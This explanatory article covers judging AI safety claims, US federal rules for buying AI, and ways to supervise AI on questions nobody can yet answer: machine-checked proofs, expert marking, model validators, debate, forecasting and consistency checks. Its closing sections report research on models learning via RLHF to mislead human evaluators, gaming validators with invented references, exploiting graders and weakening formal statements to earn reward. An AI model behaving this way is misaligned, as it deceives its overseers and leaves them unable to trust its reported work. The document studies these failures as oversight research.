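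The amount of evidence needed to call something "safe" can also depend on values, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 about accepting scientific hypotheses in general. Two doctors might agree that a drug has a 3% chance of harming a child. One considers that harm 100 times as bad as leaving the mother's pain untreated, so would advise against the drug at any probability above 1%. The other considers it 10 times as bad, so would advise against the drug only above 10%. They would therefore disagree about whether to call the drug safe. A reply can show this disagreement by giving the probability first and then explaining how different priorities lead to different advice.

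### US rules for AI that the government buys

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates them in guidance from the Office of Management and Budget:

- *Truth-seeking*: models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
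- *Ideological neutrality*: models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate replies in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

This resembles the division between facts and values, and the line is hard to draw in both cases. Vought told agencies to put the principles into new contracts, amend existing ones where practicable, and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own purchases.

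Under the OMB guidance, agencies must ask AI vendors for a usage policy, documentation about the model, resources for users and a way to report violations. This minimum is milder than the order to measure and disclose political bias that Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes. Agencies may also request the results of bias tests, for which Vought gives paired political prompts as an example, but the guidance sets no pass mark. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that agencies should also avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

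Critics object that government officials then decide which views count as neutral. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the order would push developers to fit their models to the administration's opinions. The order partly supports this concern, because its example of an ideological dogma was "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), a target of the president's party. Vought's version of the principle leaves out the example but still has agencies judge compliance, with no independent body to settle disputes.

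The guidance could go wrong on a question like whether paracetamol is safe in pregnancy. Suppose an agency buys a health chatbot that tells pregnant women the best studies have found no link between the drug and autism. An official who works for the president who warned women against the drug has to decide whether the chatbot is being truthful or failing to acknowledge uncertainty. The guidance does not tell the official to side with the president, but it offers little protection if the official does.

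In the government's defence, every buyer has to choose some standard, and asking for documents is less intrusive than dictating answers. The guidance does not regulate AI use outside the government, and it expires after two years unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it. But a developer that sells every customer the same model may change it for everyone in order to keep a government contract.

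Agencies could answer much of the criticism by publishing their test prompts, the questions they treat as settled, and their evidence for doing so. They could also invite outside review. Anthropic announced in April that it was working with three organisations, including a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a review of how its models handle political conversations and freedom of expression. Reviewers with different politics could still disagree about a pair of prompts, but the public would see what they disagreed about.

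## How can people supervise AI on questions nobody can yet answer?

An evaluator who doesn't know the answer to a question may still be able to check a proposed answer. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them. When a model answers an unresolved question, such as whether a conjecture is true, the evaluator needs a check of this kind in place of an answer key. People can check some mathematics and software almost completely, but for most other questions they have to rely on methods that catch only some wrong answers.

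### Machine-checked proofs

A *formal proof* spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to check it against the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to take enormous labour, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and is written in Lean, the proof checker mathematicians use most.

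About 45% of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more code as it obtained it. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Checking the proof in Lean would have exposed the error, because the next step would not have followed. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

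Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, if $n \geq 3$, then $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true simply because no number meets that condition, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

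Some formal statements take much more reading to check than others. OpenAI's result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function has a nine-line formal statement that uses a standard definition, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error. Another company's machine-checked theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, has a statement that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena reports never having met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that a proof exists, presumably because a wrong definition would have made the theorem false.

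For about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem and proves something else instead. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Xena had no reason to expect the other statements to be wrong, but five weeks after the release nobody had checked them systematically.

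Somebody also has to run the code. Xena could not compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had a bug that could let a false proof through, so important proofs are worth running through an independently written checker as well.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalising mathematics on a large scale but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. Definitions that nobody has read are an obvious risk, since thousands of later proofs may use them.

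### First Proof: experts read everything

Mathematicians can also mark proofs written in ordinary language, as Howlett describes in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). For the test, First Proof, a group of mathematicians collected ten research problems from colleagues in many fields. They paid experts to mark the AI replies, and the experts met at Harvard for two days in June 2026. A journal usually takes six months or more to review a proof.

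The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, the standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions". Some proofs were borderline, so the scores are ranges. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. It was built around the same ChatGPT model but could use models from other developers when it got stuck.

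The test admitted only publicly available models, and its scores are already old. OpenAI's October release, four months later, came from an unreleased model. But expert reading is still slow. If each of the four entrants answered all ten problems, the experts marked 40 replies in two days. At that rate, the same panel would need 36 days for 722 manuscripts, and the manuscript on the zeta function is 199 pages long.

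### UQ: models filter the answers before experts see them

Filtering out bad answers automatically would save experts' time. *UQ* tests this on questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. The researchers began with about 3 million unanswered questions. Automatic rules kept 33,916 that were at least two years old, had attracted enough views and votes, and still had no answer. Models then discarded questions that seemed vague, easy or impossible to answer objectively, leaving 7,685, from which people chose the final 500.

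A *validator* is a model that judges answers without an answer key. It first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question, to see whether the answer addresses what was asked. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the whole answer is correct. It repeats each check three times and rejects the answer if any check fails even once.

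To measure the validators' reliability, the researchers needed questions with known answers. They used 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, whose key has many errors of its own. The published figures imply that the main validator passed 34% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how many of the answers are right to begin with:

| Out of 1,000 answers | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are right |
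|---|---|---|---|
| 130 are right, as on the exam questions | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| 40 are right | 14 | 109 | 11% |

The results on the unsolved questions were close to those in the second row. At least one answer passed the validator on 144 questions. Experts checked 91 of these questions and confirmed a correct answer to 10, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the validator missed.

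On the exam questions, a stricter combination of two models raised the share of passing answers that were right to 40%, but it rejected three quarters of the right answers. Simple validators also overrated answers from their own developer's models. When six validators ranked five models, four of the five came first under at least one validator. *UQ* therefore uses validators to decide which answers experts should read, and ranks models only by answers that people have confirmed.

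The project relies on the idea that checking a hard answer is easier than finding one. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems because most of those answers were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have been right about 80% of the time or more. These models all date from 2025. Newer ones should be better at both tasks, but as answers improve, the remaining mistakes may become harder to spot.

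### Judging one alleged error at a time

Experts who cannot check a 50-page solution may still be able to decide whether a particular step is wrong. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this to build a test in which an answer counts as correct until a critic demonstrates a specific error.

1. One model writes a question and answers it. A second model can object that the question is ambiguous or the answer wrong, and a successful objection removes the question from the test.
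2. The second model writes its own answer. The question's author either accepts it or points to an error, such as a counterexample or a step that does not follow.
3. The two models argue about the alleged error for up to five turns each, and a panel of other models votes on it. If the panel is not unanimous, people decide.

The test has no difficulty ratings either, so a statistical model estimates them from the results. If a model has strength $\beta$ and a question has difficulty $\theta$, the estimated chance of an acceptable answer is

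$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta - \theta)}}.$$

This is 50% when strength equals difficulty, and 88% when strength is 2 units higher.

Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352, and answered one another's questions. People with a master's degree or PhD spent about 90 hours on the disputes, an average of roughly two minutes for each of the 2,464 answers. The resulting ranking correlated closely with scores in three mathematics competitions (0.82 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). This was an easy test, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and almost any sensible measure would rank those two correctly. The four strongest models clustered at the top.

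The ranking hardly changed when a weak model such as GPT-3.5 decided the disputes instead of people. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that people could judge systems more capable than themselves. However, nobody had trained the stronger models to defend their mistakes convincingly.

A successful objection shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer that draws none may still contain an error the critic missed. In this experiment, each answer had only one critic, the model that wrote the question. A critic that shares the answerer's misconception will accept the wrong answer. The method also works only when someone can point to the error in a short passage, which rules out many questions outside mathematics and programming.

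### Does debate help the judge?

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI through debate. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks a winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would give the model with the true answer an advantage.

The evidence that debate helps is mixed. A Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton found in 2024 that weak models judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also judged more accurately with debate than with no advice when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently help.

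Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate with human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). The judges assessed factual claims on subjects such as COVID-19 and were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Debate helped even some judges who started with mistaken beliefs, though less than it helped others.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, is less encouraging. They measured how often an overseer succeeds against a model rated 400 points higher on Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Debate did much better than the other three oversight games tested, but the overseer still succeeded only 51.7% of the time, and the rate fell as the gap grew.

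In a 2026 study by Marro and colleagues, weak judges did well after reading debates, but they also had an easier task because they ruled on one alleged error rather than a whole answer.

### Forecasting: wait for the outcome

Nobody knows who will win the next election, but an evaluator can score today's forecasts after the vote. Forecasts are usually probabilities, so the Brier score (the squared error, where lower is better) suits them. A forecast of 70% scores $(1 - 0.7)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't.

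The score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the best strategy is to make the first term zero by stating $q = p$.

A few questions are not enough, though. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 70% each time, and an overconfident one says 90%. After all ten, the overconfident forecaster will have the better score about 15% of the time and will tie about 23% of the time.

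Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, using its own score, which also rewards honest probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each season. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
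|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals are better ($p = 0.935$). That $p$-value implies a margin of error of about six points in each direction, so either team could be ahead by several points. Individually, four of the professionals beat every bot.

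ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. In summer 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from several developers had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each year.

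Evaluators can avoid the wait by using past events, but a model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it online. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming parity with superforecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known. A live test avoids this problem if the organisers record each forecast before the event.

Ordinary forecasting questions are also only part of what people want to know. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least equal to the best humans on these and asks how well that success carries over to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts of how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. If they lose, nobody will observe what would have happened had they won. A forecast about 2060 may be useful now, but nobody can score it in time to decide whether to trust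 the model.

### Consistency checks before the outcome is known

Some forecasts are demonstrably faulty today. Suppose a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not winning. The probabilities add up to 110%, so they cannot both be right. Reducing each by five points gives a better total Brier score whoever wins:

| Outcome | Total for 60% and 50% | Total for 55% and 45% |
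|---|---|---|
| The party wins | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| The party does not win | 0.610 | 0.605 |

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used checks like this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a strong chess engine gave opposing assessments of equivalent positions, and that an AI model recommended bail for a defendant only after they added a crime to the defendant's record. In both cases, an evaluator can see that something is wrong without the help of a grandmaster or a judge.

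In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to get better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency can therefore indicate early which forecaster is better. It cannot replace checking forecasts against outcomes, because consistent answers can all be wrong, and a model can pass the test above without using any information about the events if it gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance.

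Consistency checks work best when an evaluator can relate many questions to one another. For example, a model should not give a record a higher chance of being broken by 2030 than by 2035. But if a developer trains a model to pass these checks, the model may learn to make its answers consistent without making them more accurate.

### What changes when the marks train the model

A wrong mark in an evaluation distorts the score. Developers also use marks for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a question many times and training makes the attempts with high marks more likely, so a wrong mark can change the model.

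Suppose an answer key contains a common misconception that a model gives 5% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of that answer. The model would give it 63% of the time after five rounds and 98% after ten. Real training is less regular, but the example shows why a believable error in the key, one the model already makes occasionally, does more damage than a random one. If the model never gives the wrong answer in the key, no attempt earns a reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The faulty keys in FrontierMath would therefore have caused a different kind of problem in a training set than they did in an evaluation.

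A model's score can rise even when it is trained on wrong answers, so a rising score is poor evidence that the training answers were right. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, rewarded a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for matching deliberately incorrect answers. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by about 24 percentage points, compared with 29 when the answers were correct. Models from two other families did not benefit in the same way. Training probably brought out useful habits that Qwen already had, such as working through problems in code.

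Training can reward persuasion when nobody can check the answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win approval from evaluators, then tested them on people who had only a few minutes per question. The models became more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks. The researchers could measure this effect because they knew the right answers. Measuring it on an unresolved question would be much harder.

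The validator in *UQ* could cause the same problem if a developer used it for training. It passes 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, so at first it would favour right answers. But suppose it passes 50% of wrong answers that cite an impressive invented reference. Training would then make invented references more common, because answers containing them would be rewarded more often than right answers. The validator's original error rate would no longer apply to the answers it was judging.

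Machine-checked proofs are much safer, as long as the model does not choose what to prove. If the model writes both the formal statement and the proof, it can earn a reward by making the statement too easy. People should set the statement before training begins and prevent the model from changing it.

### The human review that remains

None of these methods removes the need for people, but the work differs.

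| Method | What people still have to do |
|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Compare the formal statement and its definitions with the intended claim, and run the code themselves |
| Expert marking | Read the whole proof, and agree beforehand which flaws are minor |
| Model validators | Check every answer that passes before calling it correct, and a sample of those rejected |
| Criticism and debate | Rule on disputed claims, and examine some answers that no critic disputed |
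| Forecasting | Define in advance what counts as the event, and settle unclear outcomes |
| Consistency checks | Find out which of two conflicting answers is wrong, and test consistent answers in another way |

When answers are used for training, people also need to inspect replies that earned high marks, ideally without seeing the marks. If they check 100 at random and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce an error-free sample only about 5% of the time. They have to repeat the check as training continues, because a model that has learned to exploit the grader will make different errors than it did when they first sampled it. They also need more time or better evidence than the original grader had, or the same persuasive mistakes may fool them.
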